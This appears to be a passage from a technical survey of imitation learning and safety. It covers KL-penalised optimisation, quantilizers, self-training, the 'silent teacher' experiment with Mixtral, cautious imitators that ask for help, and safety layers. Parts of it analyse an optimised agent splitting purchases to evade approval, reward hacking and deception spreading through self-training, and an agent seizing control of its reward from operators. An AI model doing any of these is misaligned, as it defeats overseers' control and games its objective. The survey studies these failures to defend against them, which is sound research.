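The first term measures how closely the path resembles the demonstrators' driving, and the second measures how well it meets the goal. A conventional route planner supplies the goals as points along the road. Searching for the most probable sequence can give degenerate results, such as empty outputs in machine translation, but these are less likely when the path is short and has a goal at its end.

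If the goal is a point, the second term can be a penalty of d²/(2ε), where d is the distance from the end of the path to the point and ε is a tolerance. Suppose a faulty route planner puts the point 4 metres away in the oncoming lane, and crossing into that lane lowers log q by 10. With ε = 0.5, the penalty for staying in the correct lane is 16, so the car crosses. With ε = 4, the penalty is only 2, so the car stays in its lane. The model of human driving prevents the error only if crossing lowers log q by more than it reduces the penalty.

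Rhinehart and colleagues tested this by putting every point on the wrong side of the road and raising ε. In the town where they had collected the training data, the car completed all ten trips and spent 0.34% of the time in the wrong lane. In a new town, it completed seven of ten trips and spent 3.16% of the time in the wrong lane.

With correct goals, the version of the imitative planner that did best in the new town completed every trip in traffic there without a collision. The best earlier imitation method completed 66%. For a closer comparison, Rhinehart and colleagues built a planner with the same inputs and a handwritten reward for avoiding obstacles, but no model of human driving. It completed 48% of trips and spent a fifth of its time in the wrong lane, compared with 0.11% for the imitative planner.

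They then added potholes, which none of the demonstrations contained, and a cost for hitting them. In the training town, the car hit 10 of 230 potholes, down from 177 without the cost. In the new town, it hit 35 of 154, down from 82. Avoiding potholes is useful new behaviour, but it made the driving less human. The car drove nearer the centre line and sometimes crossed it, and completed trips fell from ten to nine in the training town and from ten to seven in the new one.

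A search can also exploit errors in the model itself. In *Counterfactual Control for Free from Generative Models*, Guttenberg, Yu and Kanai (2017) fitted a model to a simulated cart's own attempts to balance a pole. The model represents each possible future as a short list of numbers, and a program adjusts those numbers until the predicted future scores well. With two numbers, the cart learned to balance the pole and could also follow a moving target, which was not part of its training. When the list was too long, the cart never learned to balance properly. Guttenberg and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers gave the search more ways to reach unrealistic futures that scored well.

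### Why exponential weighting is the same as a KL penalty

A less aggressive approach than searching for the best trajectory is to keep sampling but favour high scores. Let p(τ) be the model's probability for a trajectory τ and r(τ) its score. Multiply each p(τ) by e^(r(τ)/β), where β is a positive number, and rescale:

q*(τ) = p(τ) e^(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(τ) e^(r(τ)/β) over all trajectories. A designer could instead train a policy q by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the model:

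J(q) = average of r(τ) under q − β × KL(q ‖ p)

The two methods have the same solution. Taking logarithms in the definition of q* gives

r(τ) = β log [q*(τ) / p(τ)] + β log Z

Substituting this for r(τ) in J(q) cancels p:

J(q) = β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ q*)

The first term doesn't depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so q* is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the result as a Bayesian update, with the model of human behaviour as the prior and the score as the evidence. When β is small, the score is nearly conclusive evidence, and when β is large, it changes the prior only slightly.

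The same distribution is available through requests for a return. In the appendix to *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks explains that a program can first draw a return R with probability proportional to P(R)e^R, then ask a Decision Transformer for a trajectory with that return. (This is the case β = 1.)

In practice the penalty may matter less than the mathematics suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance from the model. The penalty can raise the measured score at a given distance without improving what the designers wanted.

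### Drawing from the best five per cent

*Quantilizers* are a more cautious alternative, which Jessica Taylor analysed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the model's possible actions by score, keeps the best few per cent of the probability and samples from that part. Suppose people take three actions with probabilities 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001, and the actions score 0, 1 and 20. A quantilizer set to 5% keeps all of the rarest action's 0.0001, fills the remaining 0.0499 from the action that scores 1, and rescales. These are the resulting probabilities under each method, with β = 1 for the exponential weighting:

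| Method | Scores 0 | Scores 1 | Scores 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the model | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% |
| Request a score of 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Request a score of 20 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Draw from the best 5% | 0 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Weight by e^score | 0.002% | 0.0006% | 99.998% |

Exponential weighting multiplies the rare action's 0.0001 by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so that action takes nearly all the probability. Raising β to 10 would cut its probability to 0.07%, but if its score were 200 instead of 20, it would again take nearly all the probability. The higher score would not affect the quantilizer, because it uses only the order of the scores.

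A high score could mean that an action is excellent or that the scoring has failed. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, gives a reason to trust the score more for actions people often take than for rare ones. People who write a score may overlook some possible failures, but they are unlikely to forget the mistakes they often make themselves.

A 5% quantilizer can make any action at most 20 times as probable as it is under the model. Actions with zero probability under the model stay at zero, and the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 20 times that of people. This guarantee is useful only if the original risk is small enough. Suppose people cause a disaster once in 10,000 actions and the quantilizer causes one once in 500, the most the bound allows. Over 1,000 independent actions, the chance of at least one disaster rises from about 10% to 86%.

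The limit is also relative to the model's behaviour, not that of the people it imitates. If the operators never break a vase but their imitator does so in 0.34% of hours, a quantilizer that selects whole hours of behaviour could break one in up to 6.8% of hours. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Ordinary actions that add up to an extraordinary plan

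A commenter on Marks's essay objected that actions that each look human often add up to a long-term plan that no human would follow. Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for purchases above £1,000, and one order in twenty comes to just under that amount. A program that places orders scores higher the more it buys without approval. If it always draws from the highest-scoring 5% of orders, every order it places will come to just under £1,000.

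Any one of these orders is ordinary. But if human buyers choose each order independently, they place ten such orders in a row only about once in 10 trillion series (20¹⁰). An auditor who saw the series would suspect that someone had split up a large purchase to avoid approval. The limit of 20 applied to each action, so the limit for the series of ten was 20¹⁰.

The program could instead rank whole series of orders and draw from the best 5% of those. No series would then be more than 20 times as likely as it is among human buyers. This restores the guarantee but gives up most of the benefit, since the program can do no better than the best 5% of what people already do. For a task that takes months, ranking whole plans would also require predicting how each one turns out.

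### Training the model on its own output

Marks proposes moving a model further beyond its demonstrators by continuing to train it on its own output. The model first learns from human recordings. It then acts in its environment, a program records and scores the results, and the model trains on a mixture of old and new recordings. His preferred version is a quantilizer that targets a return at, say, the 95th percentile of those observed so far, so the target rises as performance improves. Another commenter pointed out that the improvement has to come from the environment and its rewards. A model that only sampled imagined trajectories and trained on them would not change on average.

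Marks acknowledges that this could eventually lead the model to rate breaking vases, reward hacking and deception as both normal and rewarding. He expects such behaviour to spread slowly, though, because a model trained on human behaviour would still rate a newly discovered strategy as unusual. That would give human supervisors time to notice it and give it a low score. He also suggests always drawing a fixed share of the training data, perhaps half, from the original human recordings.

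A commenter disputed that the spread would be slow, arguing that a capable model learns how its environment works, so discovering an exploit once may be enough. Suppose returns have averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 15, and the agent then stumbles on an exploit worth 10,000. The commenter argued that the model's whole estimate of possible returns would change, including the 95th percentile, and its behaviour would switch immediately.

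Marks replied with an example in which the memory holds 10,000 episodes and only one of the 500 in the top 5% uses the exploit. A model that always used the exploit when asked for a top-5% return would predict the other 499 badly, so training should not produce such a model. The commenter had assumed that the model keeps no record of past episodes. Marks pointed out that the *online decision transformer*, which his proposal builds on, does keep one, and that a program can take the target return directly from it. The model also learns to imitate the behaviour in past episodes with that return, rather than to do whatever makes the return most likely.

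Marks seems right about what training rewards, but his count leaves less time than it suggests. Suppose the model fits its memory exactly, the exploit always works and outscores everything else, and each round of practice replaces all the stored episodes except those reserved for human data. The exploit then spreads through the agent's new episodes as follows:

| Round of practice | No human data kept | Half the memory kept for human data |
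|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

In each round, the exploit's share of the agent's behaviour is 20 times its share of the memory, until it fills the top 5%. Keeping human data slows the spread but doesn't stop it, because the exploit takes over every request once it makes up a twentieth of the memory. The supervisors do get a warning, since with no human data kept, about 20 of the 10,000 episodes in the first round use the exploit, and about 400 in the second. Replacing less of the memory each time would give them more rounds to react.

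A real network might be slower or faster than this, since it doesn't fit its memory exactly. The commenter noted that a larger model may also plan internally, or learn of an exploit from text without trying it. Marks proposed measuring the speed in small simulated worlds. In one, an agent that should water tomatoes can earn reward by putting a bucket on its head, and the measurement would show whether it starts doing this suddenly or hesitantly.

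### A limit based on an imitation is weaker than it looks

The methods so far keep the optimiser close to a model of human behaviour rather than to human behaviour itself. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this difference can make a KL limit ineffective, even if the model is an excellent imitator.

Part of the problem is the direction of the divergence. Training the imitator makes KL(humans ‖ imitator) small, and the limit on the agent keeps KL(agent ‖ imitator) small, but neither ensures that KL(agent ‖ humans) is small. If the imitator and the agent both step into an open manhole 1% of the time and people never do, the first two divergences are negligible but the third is infinite.

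The limit also allows the agent to make an act more likely than it is under the imitator. If an act has probability p under the imitator, an agent that always does it diverges from the imitator by log(1/p) nats. For example, if the imitator breaks a vase with probability 0.34%, an agent that always breaks it diverges by 5.7 nats. In the three-action example, exponential weighting diverges from the imitator by 9.2 nats, and the quantilizer by only 2.3.

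Cohen and colleagues ask how small these probabilities can be in a situation that has never arisen before. They analyse an ideal imitator that averages the predictions of every possible computer program. A program's initial weight halves with each extra bit of its length, then rises or falls according to how well the program predicted the recorded actions. This is *Solomonoff induction*, a formal version of the preference for simple explanations, and no computer can carry it out exactly. The proof of their main theorem is a construction:

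1. Take any program P in the average, and an event E that has never happened.
2. Write a second program, P′, that acts like P until E happens and then follows a policy with a nearly perfect score.
3. P′ is longer than P by Δ bits, which describe the event, the score and how to find such a policy. Its initial weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times P's.
4. Until E happens, P and P′ make identical predictions, so no recording of human behaviour can change the ratio of their weights.
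5. When E happens, programs like P′ hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it.

It follows that

KL(high-scoring policy ‖ imitator) ≤ Δ bits

from that moment on, however safely the demonstrators behaved. If Δ is 40 bits, the policy costs at most 28 nats. Spread over a million actions, this is less than 0.00003 nats per action, so a limit per action can look very strict and still allow the switch. An agent could also imitate people perfectly until E happens and save its whole allowance for afterwards.

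More demonstrations barely help. The size of the data set doesn't appear in the bound. Extra demonstrations matter only because they include simple events that would otherwise be new, and such events never run out. For example, reaching a particular date is an event, and some dates far in the future can be described very briefly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous data sets. The guarantee that Foster and colleagues proved for behaviour cloning doesn't apply here, because it covers only the kinds of situation in which the demonstrators acted.

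The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy exists within the limit, but not that training will find it. The policy's danger also depends on the assumption that a nearly perfect score is a bad sign. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that could earn the maximum reward permanently only by taking control of the reward from its operators. Δ also includes a number that specifies how high the policy must score, combined with the probability the imitator gave to everything that has happened. If that number has a long description, the bound is weaker. They expect simple patterns in the imitator's predictions to shorten the description.

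KL divergence is still better than *total variation distance*, which measures how much probability an agent moves from some actions to others. A limit of 1% on total variation distance would let an agent assign 1% probability to an act that no human would ever take, even if the model of people were perfect. A finite KL divergence from a perfect model rules that act out. For imperfect models, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

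Neural networks can have the opposite fault to the ideal imitator, which keeps every simple possibility open. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied cloned policies that predict a bell curve over continuous actions. Away from the demonstrations, the curve often became extremely narrow, as though the network were certain what the demonstrator would do. The KL penalty contains the term

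(agent's mean action − cloned mean action)² / (2σ²)

where σ is the width of the cloned curve. For a difference of 0.1, this term is 0.5 if σ is 0.1, and 5,000 if σ is 0.001. The penalty then forces the agent to copy a poor guess in exactly the situations where the model knows least. Performance improved substantially when Rudner and colleagues used a model whose uncertainty grows away from the data.

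### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also trained a real language model to see whether an optimiser would exploit an imitator in this way. They used the base version of Mixtral, which only predicts text. Mixtral was openly available and nearly state of the art at the time. One copy played a student in a written conversation. The agent played the teacher and received a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, depending on how positive a separate program judged it to be. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

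The limit applied to the whole conversation and was either 10 or 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral's predictions of what the teacher would write. Cohen and colleagues had first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a good setting. A low penalty didn't restrain the agent once it had found a rewarding strategy, and a high one kept it from learning anything.

When allowed 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program rated an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. Most of the divergence came at the start, because after a few silent turns Mixtral itself predicted more silence, and continuing added almost none. With 10 nats, the teacher couldn't change the spacing or reliably keep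 the student silent, but it used nearly all of the allowed divergence moving in that direction.

A divergence of ten nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the model would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations (e¹⁰). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent is further from human behaviour than from the model of it, as the theory predicts. However, they based this on plausibility and did not measure how often such conversations occur in Mixtral's training data.

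Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversations without changing the budgets, which halved the allowance per token. Silent turns remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, because a longer conversation leaves more time after the switch. They therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

Finally, they asked another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to compare pairs of conversations:

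| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat teacher against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against 10-nat teacher | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

More optimisation made the teacher much worse and much simpler. The results come from only six training runs, three for each budget. Cohen and colleagues discarded a seventh run, whose agent had learned to earn much less reward than the others, so the results are evidence of what happens when the optimisation succeeds but not of how often it succeeds.

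Cohen and colleagues say that the experiment does not directly validate their theorem, because both Mixtral and the reinforcement learning were too weak. The experiment does support the claim that a policy can behave in simple, inhuman ways while staying close to an imitator, and that an optimiser will find such behaviour. It does not verify another step in their argument, that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are simple *because* they maximise reward. Silence was probably the best strategy for this score, but it would have been just as simple if it had earned no reward.

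## How can a learner be protected against cases its demonstrations lack?

A learner can ask a person what to do, train on artificial versions of the missing cases, learn from recordings of what to avoid, or act through a program that blocks dangerous actions. Each method has worked in at least some tests. Only asking for help has a guarantee that covers dangers nobody has described, but that guarantee applies to an idealised learner that nobody can yet build for a realistic task.

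### Asking before acting

DAgger asks the demonstrator about situations that the imitator's mistakes have already produced, so it needs a world that someone can reset. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, consider an imitator that never gets a reset, such as a driving program with only one car. Their imitator asks before it acts:

1. It holds many candidate models of the demonstrator. Each has a weight, which rises or falls according to how well the model predicted the demonstrator's actions.
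2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. The designer chooses α, which is a very small number.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the remaining models assigns.
4. It acts with those probabilities, which usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it hands the choice to the demonstrator, whose action then updates the weights.

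Suppose a robot beside a vase has two models of its operator, with equal weights:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go around | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Wait | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Knock it over | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Ask the operator | | | 0 | 0.30 |

An imitator that averaged the two models would knock the vase over 10% of the time. The cautious imitator never knocks it over, but asks for help 30% of the time. If the operator always responds by going around the vase, each response cuts model B's weight relative to model A's by a third. With α = 0.01, the cautious imitator discards model B after 12 such responses and stops asking for help in this situation.

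Why this is safe follows from step 3. Suppose the demonstrator's true policy is among the models that the imitator keeps. The lowest probability for an action then can't be higher than the demonstrator's own. If θ is the chance of asking, the demonstrator's answers add θ times the demonstrator's probability, so

P(action) ≤ (1 + θ) × P(demonstrator takes the action)

An action that the demonstrator would never take keeps a probability of zero, and any other action becomes at most twice as likely at that step. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true policy always stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. They also prove that the questions become rarer, because the expected sum of θ³ over all time is finite. From these results they derive an upper bound on the probability of any event within t steps, as long as the true policy stays in the set.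 The bound approaches zero as the demonstrator's probability of causing the event does.

A simulation illustrates the method with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request, she says yes or no to four features, such as a Michelin star or plenty of vegetarian dishes. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the agent. A client leaves if some other set of preferences explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's own. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked the agent about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. Clients requested a restaurant in only three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked about roughly 4% of requests.

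In this example α was 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models start with equal weight, the true one has at most about a 5-in-a-billion chance of ever dropping out. The same limit applies to the chance that the learner does something the agent would never do, such as sending a client who insists on a Michelin star to a restaurant without one. For things the agent would do rarely, the proven limit is useless here, because it falls below 100% only for events whose probability under the agent is less than about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). The simulation went much better than the theory guarantees.

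The guarantee holds only under demanding conditions. The demonstrator's exact policy has to be among the candidates, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is infeasible in many settings. The designer has to set α well below that policy's starting weight without knowing the policy, and the world has to respond to the imitator's actions as it would to the demonstrator's. The demonstrator also has to be available whenever the imitator asks. An hour's delay that is acceptable for a travel agent would be too long for a car at a junction.

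Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite several experiments with less ambitious versions of this approach, in which an imitator hands control to the demonstrator when a network predicts a large error or when several imitators disagree. The methods worked well, but they were tested in environments that restart after a failure.

### A KL limit that holds

In theory, the same idea fixes the KL limits that fail when an optimiser exploits an ordinary imitator. An agent that always knocks the vase over diverges from the averaged model in the table by log(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats, which many limits would allow. Its divergence is infinite if the lowest probabilities are used instead.

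The general argument by Cohen and colleagues, in their paper on KL limits, is just as short. Let μ be the demonstrator, ν the cautious imitator and π the optimised agent. If ν(a) ≤ μ(a) for every action, then log[π(a)/ν(a)] is at least log[π(a)/μ(a)], and averaging over the agent's actions gives

KL(π ‖ ν) ≥ KL(π ‖ μ)

An agent that stays within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the people themselves. This disarms the programs in their earlier theorem that imitate people until some new event and then switch to a high-scoring policy. In an average, one such program is enough to give the policy some probability. When the imitator takes the minimum, one program that rules the policy out is enough to remove it. (The agent can still make some rare human acts routine, so the limit is only absolute for acts that people never take.)

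Sometimes the models disagree so completely that every action gets zero probability from at least one of them. No policy is then within the limit, so the agent must be able to decline to act and, ideally, ask for help.

Nobody knows a practical way to do this for a large neural network. The exact method needs the weight of every plausible model of the demonstrator. An obvious approximation is to train several networks and take the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Networks trained on the same recordings may share a mistake, and taking the minimum would not remove it.

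A language model using this method could also ask too many questions. Suppose several good models agree on 95% of the probability for each next token, leaving a 5% chance that the imitator asks a question. Its chance of writing 100 tokens without asking would be only 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). Most of its questions would be about harmless choices of wording, because the method treats every disagreement alike.

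### Disturbing the recordings

Developers can also create the missing situations before the learner acts. *ChauffeurNet* (2018), by Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale of the self-driving company Waymo, reports that 30 million examples of ordinary driving were not enough for behaviour cloning to handle complex situations. They therefore took a recorded path, moved a point in the middle sideways or turned the car slightly, and fitted a smooth path through the new point and back to the original path. The network could then learn to return, much as ALVINN did from its shifted images.

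Some of the altered paths hit another vehicle or left the road. Bansal and colleagues therefore added penalties to the imitation loss for predicted positions that overlapped with another object or lay off the road. The collision penalty would rarely have applied without the altered paths, because the human drivers didn't collide with anything. The network would also have learned to copy the altered paths, including those that ended in a collision, if there had been no penalties. The model trained with both changes handled situations in simulation where plain cloning failed, and it also drove a real car.

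Shifting a car's position in the demonstrations protects the learner mainly against the consequences of its own small errors. Moving the car half a metre to the left creates a situation that requires a correction, but it will never create a child running out from behind a bus.

### Generating rare scenes

Since 2025, developers of self-driving cars have used large generative models to produce such scenes. GAIA-2, which the British company Wayve announced that year, generates matching video for several cameras on a car. A user can specify the weather, the road and the movements of other vehicles, and so can request an abrupt cut-in or an emergency stop. In 2026 Waymo announced its World Model, which generates both camera and laser data for scenes such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

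Generated critical scenes address the statistical problem that Liu and Feng described, in which a learner rarely receives a useful signal about danger. Adding enough of them to raise the share of critical training examples from one in a million to one in a hundred would reduce Liu and Feng's variance factor from a million to a hundred.

However, the generator also learned from recordings in which these events are rare. It may have learned from ordinary video what an elephant looks like, but it has probably seen very few elephants react to a car. So a realistic picture is weak evidence that the events in it would happen the same way on a real road. A learner trained on a wrong reaction could be worse prepared than one with no example.

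A generated scene also lacks a demonstrator. Someone can drive through it and record what they do, which is still imitation but requires human work for each scene. Otherwise, a program has to score the learner's attempts, which is reward-based training in a simulator.

### Showing a person what might happen

In the methods so far, an engineer decides which dangers to create. *ReQueST* lets a program search for them. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, describe it as follows:

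1. A network learns to predict how the environment responds to actions, from random movements or safe demonstrations.
2. A program uses this network to invent trajectories, without carrying them out.
3. A person gives each step of an invented trajectory a reward.
4. A second set of networks learns to predict these rewards, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
5. When the person is satisfied with the predictions, an agent plans its actions to maximise the predicted reward.

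The program looks for four kinds of trajectory: those on which the reward networks disagree most, because a person's answer is most informative there; those with the highest predicted reward, to reveal reward hacking before an agent can do it for real; those with the lowest predicted reward, to provide examples of danger; and those that differ most from earlier trajectories.

Leike and Reddy tested this on a two-dimensional plane with a goal and a trap. The agent started in the lower left corner, far from the trap, during training and in the upper right corner, near it, during testing. Methods that collected data by acting in the training environment quickly found the goal but never learned about the trap, and they crashed in roughly 70% to 90% of tests. With enough questions, ReQueST's crash rate fell to zero, though the agent reached the goal in only about 60% to 80% of tests. In a car-racing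 video game, ReQueST earned a reward of nearly 1,700 at its best, while the other methods stayed below 1,000.

In the racing game, the car drove straight onto the grass in trajectories invented to get low rewards, as intended, but unexpectedly stood still in those invented to be novel. Leike and Reddy found that the usefulness of each kind of trajectory depended on the task and on how much data they had already collected.

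The experiments used simulated users instead of people, so they don't show how reliably a person would recognise danger in an invented scene. The larger difficulty is step 1. On an empty plane, movement into a trap follows the same rules as movement anywhere else, so a network can predict it without any examples of traps in its training data. But safe household recordings contain no falling vases, so a network trained on them might predict that the arm passes straight through the vase. A person who watched that trajectory would see no reason to give it a low reward.

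### Learning from recordings of what to avoid

Sometimes the dangerous behaviour has already been recorded, for example in accident records or in conversations that users report as abusive. Filtering out such material, as O'Brien and colleagues did with text about hazardous biology, would discard the examples that the next two methods need.

Both methods use *non-preferred trajectories*, which are recordings of behaviour to be avoided. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran start in *SafeMIL* (2025) with 50 non-preferred trajectories and 200 unlabelled ones. All of them show an agent doing its task well, but an unknown share of the unlabelled ones are also dangerous. None has a reward or a cost attached. (A *cost* here is a number that measures how far a step violates a safety rule.)

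The program draws a group of 128 short pieces from the non-preferred set and another from the unlabelled set. A network gives each step a cost between 0 and 1. Training raises the average total cost of the non-preferred pieces relative to the unlabelled ones, with the formula Christiano and colleagues used to learn from people's choices between clips. Large groups matter because a single unlabelled trajectory may be as dangerous as a non-preferred one. If only 10% of the unlabelled trajectories are safe, a group of 8 has a 57% chance of including a safe one, and a group of 128 almost certainly does.

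The policy then learns by behaviour cloning on the unlabelled recordings, weighting each trajectory by e^(−cost/β). The experiments used β = 0.5, so a trajectory with an estimated cost of 0.5 counts about 55 times as much as one with an estimated cost of 2.5.

Three of the six tests involved simulated robots that had to move as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit. In the table, a comparison method with access to the true rewards and costs has a cost of 0 and a return of 1.

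| Robot | Cost, plain cloning | Cost, best competitor | Cost, SafeMIL | Return, SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 14.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 0.99 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 | 0.87 |
| Ant | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

In three of six tests, SafeMIL cut the safety cost greatly with little or no loss of performance. In the other three, where a simulated robot had to navigate among hazards, it beat the best competitor once and lost twice. The headline median improvement of 3.7 times over the best competitor does not show this spread. The six ratios range from 0.12 to 29.88, and the median is halfway between the middle two, 1.86 and 5.54.

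The tests also made the two kinds of behaviour unusually easy to tell apart, because the safe trajectories came from the lowest-cost quarter of a larger collection and the non-preferred ones from the highest-cost quarter. *OSIL* (2026), by the same researchers, removed that simplification by letting the unlabelled recordings have any level of cost.

OSIL also trains a network to estimate the total *future* cost of an action, because an action may be harmless in itself but lead into danger. The policy then minimises

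−average log π(a | s) + λ × estimated future cost of the policy's own actions

The program raises λ when the policy's actions look more costly than the recorded ones. Across the six tasks, its policies were nearly 2.8 times safer than those of the best competitor, and about as safe as those of a method given the true costs.

OSIL became gradually less safe as the number of non-preferred trajectories fell from 50 to 5, but it still did better than the other methods. It also did better than them when a fifth of the non-preferred trajectories were mislabelled. But no method learned a safer policy in either of the two environments tested when the researchers put low-reward behaviour in the same set as dangerous behaviour. An agent can do a task badly in many ways, such as standing still or going in circles, and those examples left too few to show what was dangerous.

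*OSIL* warns that the agent may not learn to avoid undesirable behaviour that is missing from the non-preferred set. If the only violations in that set are cars running red lights, the network has no evidence that tailgating is dangerous. The network may also learn the wrong difference between the two sets. If all the recorded violations happened at night, it could assign a high cost to darkness, which is the same error as braking because a dashboard light is on.

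### Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous

A designer who has only safe demonstrations can make the opposite assumption and penalise any situation that doesn't resemble them. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, do this for an agent that practises with a task reward but doesn't know the safety rules. A network estimates the probability φ that a situation belongs to the demonstrations, and the agent receives roughly

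φ × task reward + (1 − φ) × log φ

If the task reward is 1, a familiar situation with φ = 0.9 is worth 0.89, and an unfamiliar one with φ = 0.1 is worth −1.97. The method also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar situation above the nearest demonstrated one. Because the method scores each step separately, an agent that has left familiar situations can still gain by returning to them. If it multiplied the probabilities along a whole trajectory, 100 steps that were each 99% likely to be safe would have only a 37% chance of all being safe, and the agent would become very cautious.

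This gives some protection against dangers nobody has named, but it also penalises harmless novelty, including better ways of doing the task. The agent also has to practise, and may enter dangerous situations while still learning to avoid them.

### Blocking unsafe actions

A *safety layer* is a program between the policy and the machine that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) describes one for policies that learn to drive by imitation. For each of a sample of possible actions, the layer checks whether the car could still carry out a fallback manoeuvre afterwards, such as an emergency stop, without a collision, even if other drivers behave as badly as the designers allow for. It then uses a limit on how quickly outcomes change with the action to decide which neighbouring actions are also safe.

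Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second with a stationary lorry 22 metres ahead. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and it chooses a new action every second. If it accelerates at a for one second and then brakes, it needs

10 + a/2 + (10 + a)²/10 metres

The car needs 20 metres to stop if it keeps its speed before braking, and 25.4 metres if it first accelerates at 2 m/s². The layer would allow acceleration of up to about 0.8 m/s², so if the policy proposes 2 m/s², the layer lowers it. Calculating this limit requires no recording of a crash, so the layer can protect a car in situations that no demonstration contains.

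Geiger and Straehle show that training with the layer is better than adding it afterwards. When the layer is present during training, the imitation error grows in proportion to the length of the task. When it is added only in use, the error can grow with the square of the length, because the layer's corrections can lead a policy trained without them into unfamiliar situations. They also tested the method on recordings of real drivers interacting, and found that it was practical to compute and imitated the drivers well.

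The protection depends on how accurately the program models the world. On ice that halves the braking force, the car in the example would need 30 metres to stop even if it kept its speed. If the layer's model doesn't account for the ice, it would approve an action that ends in a collision.

### Hidden rewards and unforeseen dangers

Most of these remedies bring back an evaluation of outcomes that plain imitation does without:

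| Remedy | Reward or cost it uses | Protection against dangers nobody thought of |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for help | None | Yes, if plausible models of the demonstrator disagree |
| Disturbed recordings (ChauffeurNet) | Penalties that engineers write | Little beyond recovery from small errors |
| Generated scenes | None if a person drives, otherwise a score | Only if the generator happens to produce them |
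| Invented trajectories (ReQueST) | Rewards that a person assigns | Some, if the predictions are right and the person notices |
| Non-preferred trajectories (SafeMIL, OSIL) | A cost learned from labelled recordings | Only if they resemble a recorded danger |
| Penalties for unfamiliarity (Papadopoulos and Vouros) | A task reward and a penalty | Some, at the price of avoiding harmless novelty |
| Safety layer | A rule about which outcomes are unacceptable | None outside the rule, though it works in new situations |

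A partial score of this kind is easier to write than a full reward because it only has to specify what a collision is, and imitation can supply everything else about good driving. A policy can still exploit the score by staying parked, since it then never drives into anything, so ChauffeurNet's training also encouraged progress.

Asking for help is the only remedy in the table that needs neither a score nor a list of dangers, but it works only if the learner has the information that would make a person hesitate. Suppose that in every recording, someone who enters a dark kitchen turns on the light. One evening the kitchen is full of gas, and a spark from the switch could ignite it. A person would smell the gas and leave the switch alone. A robot with only a camera receives the same picture as on any other evening, so its models of the person all predict the same action, and it turns on the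 light without asking. A gas detector would prevent this, but someone would have to anticipate a gas leak to install one.
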